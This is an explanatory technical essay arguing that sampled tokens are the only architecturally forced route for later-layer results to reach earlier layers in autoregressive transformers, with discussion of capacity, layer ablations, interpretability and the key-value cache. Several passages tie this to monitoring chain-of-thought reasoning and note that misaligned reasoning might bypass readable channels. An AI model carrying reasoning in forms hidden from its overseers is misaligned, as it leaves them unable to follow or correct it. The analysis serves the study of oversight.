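# Sampled Tokens as the Only Architecturally Forced Interface in Autoregressive Transformers

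## How a transformer generates text, and what the claim says

An autoregressive transformer is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time and takes each one back in as input before producing the next. The transformer design dates from 2017, and most large language models still use some version of it. Inside the network, the computation runs on long lists of numbers that people cannot easily read. At the end of each step, the network reduces the output of its last layer to a single token from a fixed list and feeds that token back into the first layer. The claim is that the architecture forces computation through a narrow, fixed format only at this point, and not at the boundaries between layers.

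### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The pieces of text are called tokens. Each token is an item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model. The model has an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that training adjusts.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, illustrates the sizes involved. NVIDIA (2025) lists its vocabulary as 201,088 tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* lists 24 layers, and the model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, reports that the vector passing through them has 2,880 numbers.

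That vector is the residual stream, also known as the hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. What a layer has added stays there unless a later layer removes it. At any height in the stack, then, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) writes the update for one layer as

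h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention part adds and m(ℓ) is what its feed-forward part adds.

Every position in the text has its own stream. The feed-forward part of a layer works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The attention part computes a query from the stream at the current position and compares it with a key at each position up to and including the current one. The better the match, the more weight that position gets. Attention then adds a weighted mix of those positions' value vectors to the current stream. Each layer computes its keys and values from the streams it receives. In layer 10, the keys and values for an earlier word therefore reflect only the first nine layers of processing, even if the model has already run all 24 layers for that word.

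Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so later tokens can't change its keys and values. Software stores these for reuse in the key-value cache, which saves a great deal of time. In principle the model could do without it. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched off the cache in six small models and recomputed everything from scratch, always taking the most probable token. The models produced exactly the same tokens as they had with the cache.

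### One decoding step

Suppose someone asks gpt-oss-20b for twice seven plus three, and the model has written "Twice seven is". One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, will produce the token after "is", the newest token.

The software looks up the embedding of "is", and those 2,880 numbers become the residual stream at the new position. In layer 1, attention compares the new query with the layer-1 keys of "Twice", "seven" and the words of the question, and adds the result to the stream. Next comes the feed-forward part, which in this model consists of 32 small networks, four of them active for any one token. The software stores the layer's keys and values for "is" in the cache. Layer 2 then does the same with its own weights and section of the cache, and so on up to layer 24. The layer at which the stream comes to hold something that favours "fourteen" depends on what the model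 learned in training.

After layer 24, an output matrix turns the 2,880 numbers into 201,088 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which divides each logit by a setting called the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the probabilities add up to one. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often.

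The software then draws one token, called the sampled token, at random according to these probabilities. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) describes the loop in three steps: sample a token; if it is an ordinary one, append it to the text and repeat the process; if it is the special stop symbol, finish.

Suppose the model samples "fourteen". A new forward pass begins, with that token's embedding as the input to layer 1. Standard decoding discards the top-layer state, the vector that came out of layer 24, and the cache never holds it, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. It also discards the 201,088 probabilities, so if "14" was nearly as likely as "fourteen", layer 1 has no direct access to that information.

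The model can now add three to a number that is present from the first layer. If it had worked out the fourteen at layer 20 and written something else, only layers 21 to 24 could have used the result, both at that position and, through attention, at every later one. Layers 1 to 20 would have needed a later token that conveyed the result, or would have had to work it out again.

This is the mechanism behind chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to writing down your working in a hard maths problem. The model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, so it writes down an intermediate result and takes that text back in as input. Each token it writes starts another pass through all the layers.

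Unlike generated tokens, a prompt's tokens are all available from the start, so the software can run them through the layers in parallel. Sampling begins only after the model has processed the last prompt token. Until then, the later layers cannot send information back to the earlier ones, however long the prompt is.

### The claim in its careful form

Call a point in a computation a forced interface, between one part of the computation and another, if it passes three tests:

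- No route goes round it. Whatever gets from the first part to the second crosses at this point.
- Its format is fixed before training.
- Both of these hold whatever the model's weights turn out to be.

The third test separates architecture from habit. A developer could train a model to write a numbered plan before it acts, and the model might do so every time. But the same architecture with different weights would skip the plan, so the plan is a habit and fails the test.

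The second test concerns only format. Training can change the embedding of "fourteen" and what the model uses the word for, but it cannot add a token to the vocabulary. Whatever the weights, a sampled token can pass only one of 201,088 vectors to the first layer.

The precise claim is that, in a standard autoregressive transformer, a later layer's result can feed back into an earlier layer only through the sampled token.

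Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe the architecture in nearly these terms, distinguishing two channels between positions. The attention channel carries information upward, since a later position can read what an earlier position held at a given layer and use it in the layer above. The token channel runs from the last layer through the probabilities to the sampled token, then to the bottom of the next position, and is the only way for information to move back down the stack. Wang and colleagues call the earlier computation that survives in the cache "depth-frozen", meaning that layers above the one that produced it can read it, but it can never return to the bottom of the stack for further processing.

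It is easy to overstate this. *Tyler* (2026), a paper on reasoning in vectors instead of text, has each reasoning state pass through the embedding of a vocabulary item before it can influence later decoding at all. That is too strong. In the example above, a fourteen that the model had computed at layer 20 and never written down could still influence later tokens through layers 21 to 24. The token is the only way back down the stack, which is a narrower thing than being all that one step hands to the next. (The proof follows from the order in which the layers run, and it belongs with the key-value cache.)

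Tirosh and colleagues recount an experiment that shows how the restriction can lead to wrong answers. Some questions require two facts in sequence, such as identifying a person and then recalling something about them. In 2024 Biran and colleagues studied cases where a model retrieved the first fact so late in the stack that too few layers remained to look up the second. When they manually copied the late vector back into an earlier layer, up to 66% of the failures became correct answers. In those cases the model had stored the information it needed but had no way to send the first result back to the earlier layers that could use it.

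The claim matters for oversight because people can read tokens but cannot yet reliably read hidden states. If a model must pass its intermediate results through tokens to reason at length, someone who reads the tokens has a chance of following the reasoning, though the claim does not establish how good a chance.

### How much one token can carry

The token route can carry little information at each step. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight options carries three. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one sampled token can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. Doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit.

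A residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has a raw size of 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. In gpt-oss-20b, a token carries at most 17.6 bits and the stream takes up 46,080 bits at 16 bits per number, a ratio of about 2,600. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar ratio of about 2,700, based on a token of roughly 15 bits and a state of 2,560 numbers.

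These widely cited ratios are based on the vector's raw storage size, which is different from the information the model uses. Many of the 65,536 bits may be noise, repeat one another, or make no difference to anything the model does next. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) offers a more careful formula, in which capacity is the number of coordinates that do effective work times the logarithm of the number of distinguishable values each can take. If, for illustration, 100 coordinates do effective work and each has four distinguishable values, the vector carries up to 200 bits, which is 12 times the token's limit, not 4,000 times. Even that figure assumes that every combination of values can occur. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses similar reasoning and concludes only that a vector's effective capacity can substantially exceed a token's.

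There is some reason to think that models use much of the space. Elhage and colleagues expected demand for room in the residual stream to be very high, because every layer shares the stream and a single feed-forward part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also reported hints that some components clear out old content to make room, but this evidence doesn't establish how many bits the stream carries.

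The figure of 16.6 bits for the token is a maximum that applies only when all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, which they almost never are. After "Twice seven", for example, the word "is" is predictable, so it carries far less than 16.6 bits. The standard measure is entropy, the average surprise of a draw from the model's probabilities. It is zero when one token is certain and reaches the 16.6-bit maximum when all are equally likely.

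In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, reason through problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of its next-token predictions at more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them and above 0.672 at only a fifth. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, so four tokens in five were less uncertain than a fair coin toss. The high-entropy tokens were mostly words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning could turn one way or another, while word endings and fragments of formulas were close to certain.

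Two later papers report the same lopsided pattern. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the high end for two collections of worked mathematics, where a token needed an entropy of only about 1.55 or 1.60 to rank among the top 0.5%. That is a little over two bits, again assuming natural logarithms.

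A typical token may give the first layer more than one bit of useful information, even when its measured entropy is below one bit. These studies calculate entropy from the model's final probabilities, which are available only after every layer has run, so a token that is predictable by the last layer can still be new information to the first. If the software always picked the most probable token, the entropy of the draw would be zero, yet "fourteen" would still give layer 1 a result that layer 1 had not computed. The low entropies show how rarely the draw could have produced a different token. The limit on what a single token can pass down is still log₂ of the vocabulary size.

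## Why the boundaries between layers are not forced interfaces

Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training, but they set no such list for the vector that passes from layer 10 to layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b. Each of the vector's 2,880 numbers can take any value its number format allows, and what those values represent depends on training.

The boundary between layers 10 and 11 partly resembles a forced interface. Whatever layers 1 to 10 contribute to layers 11 to 24 must cross it in the residual stream at some position, so there is no other route between the whole lower stack and the whole upper stack. Developers also choose the length of the vector in advance, but that length is the same at every boundary and, unlike a vocabulary, it limits size without specifying what may cross. The boundary therefore fails the second test. Between individual layers it also fails the first, because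 what layer 3 writes can reach layer 20 without any layer in between having to pass it on.

### What a layer can read

Applying the update equation to layers 1 to 19 in turn gives the input to layer 20:

h(19) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(19) + m(19)]

Each layer's contribution is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the details for the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families of open models. Each part of a layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream itself, which is otherwise unchanged.

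The direct connection between layer 3 and layer 20, known as their virtual weights, is the product of the matrix layer 3 writes with and the matrix layer 20 reads with. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, virtual weights can be large even between components that never interact on the text a model actually processes. Neighbouring layers have no private channel between them, since the layers above layer 20 can also read whatever layer 19 writes.

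In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found signs of later layers erasing what earlier ones had written. Much of the first half of the network tended to write against the residual stream's existing contents, while the second half tended to reinforce them. They also tested direct connections by subtracting one layer's contribution from a later layer's input and measuring how much the later layer's output changed. Some strongly interacting pairs were far apart. The main experiments used only ten mathematics problems, so they show that long-range connections exist but not how common they are.

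### Rotating the stream

The architecture also leaves open which direction in the stream stands for what. Take a trained model and an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ gives back the original vector. Now change the weights as follows:

- Multiply every token embedding by Q, so that the stream starts as Qh instead of h.
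- Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ.
- Replace every matrix V that writes to the stream with QV, and rotate any constant that the layer adds.
- Replace the final output matrix U with UQᵀ.

Each layer now computes WQᵀQh = Wh, the same numbers as before, so everything inside the layer is unchanged, including the attention scores. Where the layer used to add a vector f to the stream, it now adds Qf. The stream becomes Qh + Qf = Q(h + f), which is the old stream rotated. This holds at every layer, and at the top UQᵀQh = Uh gives the original logits. In exact arithmetic, the two models assign the same probability to every token.

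Suppose the stream is two numbers, (3, 1), and a neuron reads it with weights (2, −1), which gives 6 − 1 = 5. Rotating both a quarter turn anticlockwise changes the stream to (−1, 3) and the weights to (1, 2). The neuron still computes −1 + 6 = 5 because the two rotations cancel.

Ashkboos and colleagues stated the general result as a theorem in 2024, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to run models on 4-bit numbers. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves it for a complete block, including attention. Someone could therefore rotate a copied model without changing its behavior. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests for whether one model derives from another. It warns that such a change can generally go undetected, although one of its tests is robust to it.

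The argument depends on how the model normalises the stream. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change that size, so rotating and normalising can be done in either order with the same result. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which has to be folded into the next read matrix before the rotation. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and an arbitrary rotation moves that direction. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the formula for rewriting the model to fix this, in which the matrix M = I − (1/D)11ᵀ subtracts the average from a stream of D numbers. Once M is folded into the neighbouring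 matrices, only RMSNorm remains and the rotation works.

Rotating the stream at a single boundary would break the model, because the layers above would read in the new coordinates what the layers below had written in the old ones. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, states that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation. The architecture therefore forces all the boundaries to use one coordinate system but does not determine which one.

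The identity of a sampled token allows no such freedom. The rotation changes the vector that represents "fourteen" at the input to layer 1, but "fourteen" remains the same item in the vocabulary. Rotating the logits would mix each token's score with many others, so the softmax would produce different probabilities and the model would write different text. Shuffling the order of the vocabulary would preserve the probabilities, but the software that turns token numbers into text would need the same shuffle, and the reader would see the same words.

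In trained models, single coordinates of the stream are special, even though they should be no more meaningful than random directions if all rotations are equivalent. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each coordinate, and rules out layer normalisation and rounding as causes. If so, even this regularity comes from how developers train the model.

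### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

The rotation argument is about what the architecture permits. In a particular trained model, layer 11 might still work only with what layer 10 produces, because training adjusts all the layers together. Researchers have tested this by running models with layers missing, repeated or out of order, without retraining.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test in which deleting the first layer did serious harm, but deleting any other single layer barely worsened the model's predictions. Lad and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models including GPT-2 and Pythia. The models kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy. Changes to the early and final layers did the most damage.

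In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes to the 32-layer Llama2-7B and to BERT-Large, a model that does not generate text. They removed a stretch of middle layers, reversed it, shuffled it, or ran its layers in parallel and averaged their outputs. Performance declined gradually in most cases. Shuffling and reversing the layers did less harm than removing them, so a layer could contribute usefully even when its input came from a layer it had never followed in training.

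The middle layers are not interchangeable, though. When Sun and colleagues replaced them all with copies of the centre layer, performance soon fell to the level of guessing, the worst result of any change they tried. They concluded that the middle layers share a way of representing information but perform different operations on it. Changing the order of the layers also hurt performance more on school mathematics problems than on common-sense questions, which fits the idea that some reasoning within a forward pass has to happen in sequence.

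A layer can matter to a model's output even when later layers barely depend on it. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping single layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on what later layers computed, yet these layers mattered as much for next-token prediction as earlier ones did. The researchers infer that the layers in the second half work largely independently of one another, each refining the probabilities for the next token. Skipping them only at earlier positions hardly changed predictions at later positions.

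More recent work has found clearer limits on removing layers. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) removed eight layers from LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The model kept 94% of its original score on school mathematics and 60% on a programming test when the selection method could not remove consecutive layers, but only 40% and 8% when it could. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which does not generate its tokens strictly one after another, so these results may not apply to autoregressive models.

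*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer autoregressive model. The researchers removed or repeated every possible block of consecutive layers and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Removing or repeating a block that included layers from both before and after layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy, and removing layers beyond 25 did little harm.

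They then searched, one question at a time, for any sequence of skipped and repeated layers that would lead to the right answer on mathematics problems. With its layers in the normal order, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 48.2% of the easiest test questions, and the search found a working sequence for 88.5% of them. The 88.5% is an upper bound, because the search used the answer key to decide which sequences worked, and with enough attempts some will succeed by luck. They also trained a small network to choose a sequence in advance, and in their main setup its first choice was always the normal order.

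The successful sequences were also fragile. Across six models, when a correction required at least two changes to the layer order, undoing one change brought back a wrong answer in 45–67% of cases. Wrong answers close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to be corrected as distant ones, so Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that most corrections were small adjustments to an answer the model had nearly reached. Trained layers can often work with input from a different layer than the one that preceded them in training, but their order still matters.

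### Learned stages and a shared workspace

The collapse around layer 6 supports the opposing view that training may create divisions that work much like interfaces, even if the architecture forces nothing at the layer boundaries. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, in which the model combines neighbouring tokens into larger units of meaning, builds features of the things under discussion, turns these into candidate next tokens, and suppresses what is irrelevant to the final choice.

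Other experiments also find differences between the middle layers and those at the ends of the network. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searched for layer sequences suited to individual inputs. The sequences it found consistently kept the early layers and skipped middle ones more often. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swapped blocks of layers between the original OLMo2 models and versions fine-tuned on example answers. Swapping early or late blocks hurt performance, but swapping middle blocks sometimes improved it slightly.

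These divisions are real features of trained models, but their positions vary. In Llama2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that only about two layers at each end differed from the middle layers, whereas the critical boundary in Qwen3-8B was at layer 6. Both models stack similar layers in the same way, so the design alone does not determine where a boundary forms.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) make the most detailed case for a learned interface. They ask whether models keep a small set of internal representations that many parts of the network can use. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace shared by many brain processes.

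Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the stream for each token in the vocabulary. At a given layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change to the stream at one position would alter the final-layer stream at that position and every later one. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a stream vector by J(ℓ), then applying the model's normalisation and output matrix, gives a score for every token. A high score for "spider" means the vector would, on average across many contexts, make the model more likely to produce "spider" at some point. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of these token directions, usually no more than 25.

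Swapping one of these directions for another during a forward pass tests whether the model uses them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. Replacing the "spider" component with "ant" changed the answer to 6, although the prompt mentions neither animal. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

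A control experiment makes the result more convincing. A separate representation of each unspoken intermediate concept was built without the lens, then split into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the J-space contents were also held fixed, exchanging the outside part changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

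The same representation can serve several operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across a wider set of concepts, 76 of 192 exchanges worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that the lens does not match well.

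The workspace spanned the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way up Sonnet 4.5. To test the lower edge without relying on the lens, researchers fed the model blends of two country names' embeddings. In early layers, the residual stream varied smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way up, it settled close to one country or the other. This is evidence of a learned stage with a fairly sharp beginning.

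In the same study, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the lens readings in that order, before the answer, 49. Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign in Llama 3.1 8B that later steps of an arithmetic problem used later layers. The two studies used different models and methods, so it remains unclear how far models arrange their reasoning in successive layers.

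The workspace is still not a forced interface, because much of the model's computation bypasses it. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" component with "French". When asked to name the language, the model output "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it still produced Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced two-step reasoning performance to close to zero but left multiple-choice exam scores almost unchanged. According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts.

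The workspace's format is also learned. When the lens directions were rotated at random and the model's weights were left unchanged, no attention heads were found that relayed the rotated versions comparably well. Rotating all the weights too, as in the argument above, would have rotated the workspace with them, and it would have worked as before. The lens is incomplete because it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

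A learned workspace could be useful to people who monitor models, and the lens is one of several tools that translate hidden states into words. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space, and they acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might not need it. They also found that suppressing the J-space reduced the model's performance on school mathematics much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps held what the model would otherwise have had to keep in the workspace.

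### Expert choices and attention heads

Two components inside the layers look more like forced interfaces than the layer boundaries do. One is the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model such as gpt-oss-20b, where a router at each layer picks four of 32 small feed-forward networks (the experts). There are 35,960 possible sets of four, so the choice carries at most 15.1 bits, slightly less than the 17.6-bit limit for a sampled token. The possible choices are also fixed before training.

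What happens after the choice is different. If ĥ is the stream that reaches the experts and g₁ to g₄ are the weights that the router gives to the selected experts E₁ to E₄, the result is

ĥ + g₁E₁(ĥ) + g₂E₂(ĥ) + g₃E₃(ĥ) + g₄E₄(ĥ)

The first term is the whole incoming stream, which passes to the next layer regardless of which experts run. Each selected expert also receives the full vector. Even if training had left every expert with an output of zero, the next layer would still receive everything that earlier layers had written. By contrast, information from the upper layers can return to layer 1 only through the sampled token.

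Westerhoff and colleagues included one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, in their search. Of the questions for which they found a working sequence of layers, 39–45% had one shorter than the normal pass, so the model could sometimes reach the right answer without a layer's expert choice. It was less tolerant of changes to its layers than the other five models, and its corrections were the most fragile. Because the experiment removed whole layers, it gives only indirect evidence about expert choices, which some newer designs try to make readable.

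Attention heads are the other candidate. The attention part of a layer has many heads, each working with a narrow slice of information. In a model whose stream has 4,096 numbers, a head might have room for only 128. Any information that moves between positions during a forward pass must go through some head.

Information does not have to pass through any single attention head, because the other heads in the layer work in parallel and later layers also have heads. A layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers each can carry 4,096 numbers. The current position's stream also bypasses attention through the same addition that bypasses the experts. The format inside a head is as arbitrary as the stream's, because rotating the values a head carries and applying the reverse rotation where the head writes its output leaves the result unchanged.

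Training can still make a few heads the main route for one kind of information, even if most next-token predictions hardly depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that were best at relaying J-space contents between positions, and switched them off. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off the same number of random heads. But when they planted a concept in the stream and asked the model what it had detected, switching off the relaying heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%.

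## What else crosses from one step to the next: the key-value cache

The key-value cache also passes from one step to the next, and it holds far more data than a token does. This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the claim, that only a token passes between steps.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, give the cache's size per token as 2 × L × H × d × b bytes. L is the number of layers, H the number of heads that store keys and values, d the length of each stored vector, and b the number of bytes per number. The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. The open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and eight such heads, with vectors of 128 numbers at two bytes each:

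2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

That is about a million bits for every token in the text. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) uses a vocabulary of 128,256 for its parameter counts. With a vocabulary that size, a token carries at most 17 bits, and its cache entry is about 60,000 times larger. Entries accumulate, so after 10,000 tokens the next step can read 1.2 GiB of stored vectors.

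The careful form of the claim survives this objection because of a restriction on which layers can read which cache entries.

### What each layer can read

Wang and colleagues, in their paper on the full-bandwidth transformer, state the restriction as an access rule. At layer ℓ, a new token can read only states that earlier positions produced below layer ℓ. In symbols, the earlier states within reach of position t at layer ℓ are

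R(t, ℓ) = {(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ}

where t′ is an earlier position and ℓ′ a lower layer. The rule holds because each layer's keys and values come from streams that only the layers below it have written to. At layer 1, the rule leaves nothing to read except the embeddings of the earlier tokens.

In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains the rule by comparing the model to a computer program. The cache is a row of memory blocks, one per layer, and the program must visit every block exactly once, in order. The later a block comes, the more computation has gone into producing its data, but the less of the program remains to process that data further.

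During generation this looks wasteful, because the early layers can't use the later blocks even though those blocks already contain data from earlier words. As nostalgebraist explains, the order exists because of training. When the whole text is available in advance, the software can run layer 1 at every position at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 could read layer 16's block, the software would have to finish each word before starting the next, and training would lose most of its parallelism.

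### Why a long chain needs a token

A chain is a sequence of layer applications in which each one uses the result of the one before it. In a model with L layers, any chain of more than L layer applications must pass through a sampled token.

To see why, take the output of layer ℓ at some position. If it does not go through a sampled token, it can travel in only two ways:

- At the same position, the residual stream carries it to layer ℓ + 1 and above.
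- At later positions, attention can read it from the cache, but under the access rule only at layer ℓ + 1 and above.

Both ways lead to a higher layer, so a chain without a sampled token visits layers in strictly increasing order and ends after at most L of them. It can continue only by returning to the same layer or a lower one, which requires a sampled token.

The argument holds for any weights because it makes no assumptions about them. It also implies that a chain passing through k sampled tokens can contain at most L × (k + 1) layer applications, where L is the number of layers. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers, a chain of 1,000 layer applications needs at least 41 sampled tokens.

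Consider a model with only four layers and a six-step calculation: start with 3, double it, add 5, double it, subtract 7, double it, and add 4. The results are 6, 11, 22, 15, 30 and 34. Suppose each step takes one layer and the model has learned no shortcut. The table lists the furthest result each layer can reach at the last token of the question and at the next position, for two choices of the next token.

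| | Last token of the question | Next position, if the model wrote "so" | Next position, if the model wrote "15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 15 (step 4) | 15 (step 4 again) | 34 (carried up) |
| Layer 3 | 22 (step 3) | 22 (step 3 again) | 34 (carried up) |
| Layer 2 | 11 (step 2) | 11 (step 2 again) | 34 (step 6) |
| Layer 1 | 6 (step 1) | 6 (step 1 again) | 30 (step 5) |

If the model wrote "so", layer 4 at the new position can read the 22 from the cache, because layer 3 produced it, but not the 15, which layer 4 produced. At best, it can subtract 7 and get 15 again. A hundred more filler words wouldn't change this. If the model wrote "15", layer 1 starts from that number and the model finishes the calculation two layers later.

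The token doesn't have to be "15". A model could continue just as well if it had learned to write "apple" whenever step 4 gave 15, or to spread the result over several tokens. But if the model would have written the same text whatever step 4 produced, step 5 would not have the result it needs. The proof therefore shows that the text must depend on the intermediate result, though a reader may not be able to recognise the result in the text.

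The proof's limit is also measured in layers, which are not the same as steps in a problem. The six steps above reduce to 8x + 10, and a model that had learned to combine them this way might need fewer than six layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the example of parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The obvious method updates a running answer once per digit. A transformer can instead combine the digits in pairs in one layer, then combine the results in pairs in each layer after that. A string of 1,000 digits then needs ten layers instead of 1,000.

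### Width without depth

The key-value cache can carry a lot of information between positions, and by many routes. In a 24-layer model whose attention can reach every earlier position, suppose information travels from the bottom of the stack at one position to the top of the stack 100 positions later. At each layer it can stay where it is or move any number of positions to the right, which gives about 5 × 10²⁴ possible routes. Every route passes through the same 24 layers once, so the extra routes let the model do more in parallel but don't lengthen the chain of sequential computation.

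Developers can change the width of the channel without changing the depth limit. DeepSeek's models compress the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one smaller vector. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the resulting cache takes 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama-3.1-405B. In both models, a chain that doesn't pass through sampled tokens still can't be longer than the number of layers.

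The full-bandwidth transformer widens a different path by feeding the previous top-layer state back to layer 1 together with the sampled token. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not change the order of magnitude of the longest possible chain during generation, which is roughly T × L layer applications for T tokens and L layers. In a standard transformer, however, that chain must pass through a token at least once every L layers, whereas in the new design it can pass through the hidden state instead.

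The cache also bears on whether models can report on their own earlier processing. Under the access rule, later positions can read what earlier positions computed at every layer, except for the last layer's output. If a model received only its own text, any report on its earlier processing would have to be a guess based on that text.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model uses the information held in this cache. They inserted a concept into the internal states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it read an earlier part of the conversation, so that the change remained in the cache. When asked about it, the model denied in its sampled answers that anything had happened, but its residual stream contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. Telling the model accurately how such introspection could work raised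 its sensitivity to an insertion from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted. Its responses gave 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of the 3.2 bits that perfect identification would give. This is good evidence that a model can use information in the cache that does not appear in the text. But the researchers inserted that information themselves, and ordinary operation does not put information of that kind in the cache.

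### Rebuilding the cache from the text

In ordinary use, the only way to fill the cache is to run the model on tokens, so the weights and those tokens determine every key and value. That is why Qasim and colleagues could switch the cache off and still generate the same tokens.

Companies that run language models rely on this fact when memory is short. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) describes how the serving software vLLM can discard a conversation's cache and regenerate it later. To regenerate it, vLLM appends the tokens the model has generated to the user's prompt and processes the result as one long prompt, in a single parallel pass through the layers.

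Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, conclude that the tokens are the only thing that carries information from one step to the next. They write generation as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the whole text after k steps, M is the model, including the random draw, and ⊕ appends the new token. The formula has no term for the cache.

The cache takes up a million bits per token but can distinguish at most 17 bits' worth of possibilities per token. With a vocabulary of 128,256, there are 128,256ⁿ possible texts of n tokens, and each text produces exactly one cache. The rest of the million bits hold the results of computation on the text, which are useful to the next step but add no information that the text and weights don't already determine.

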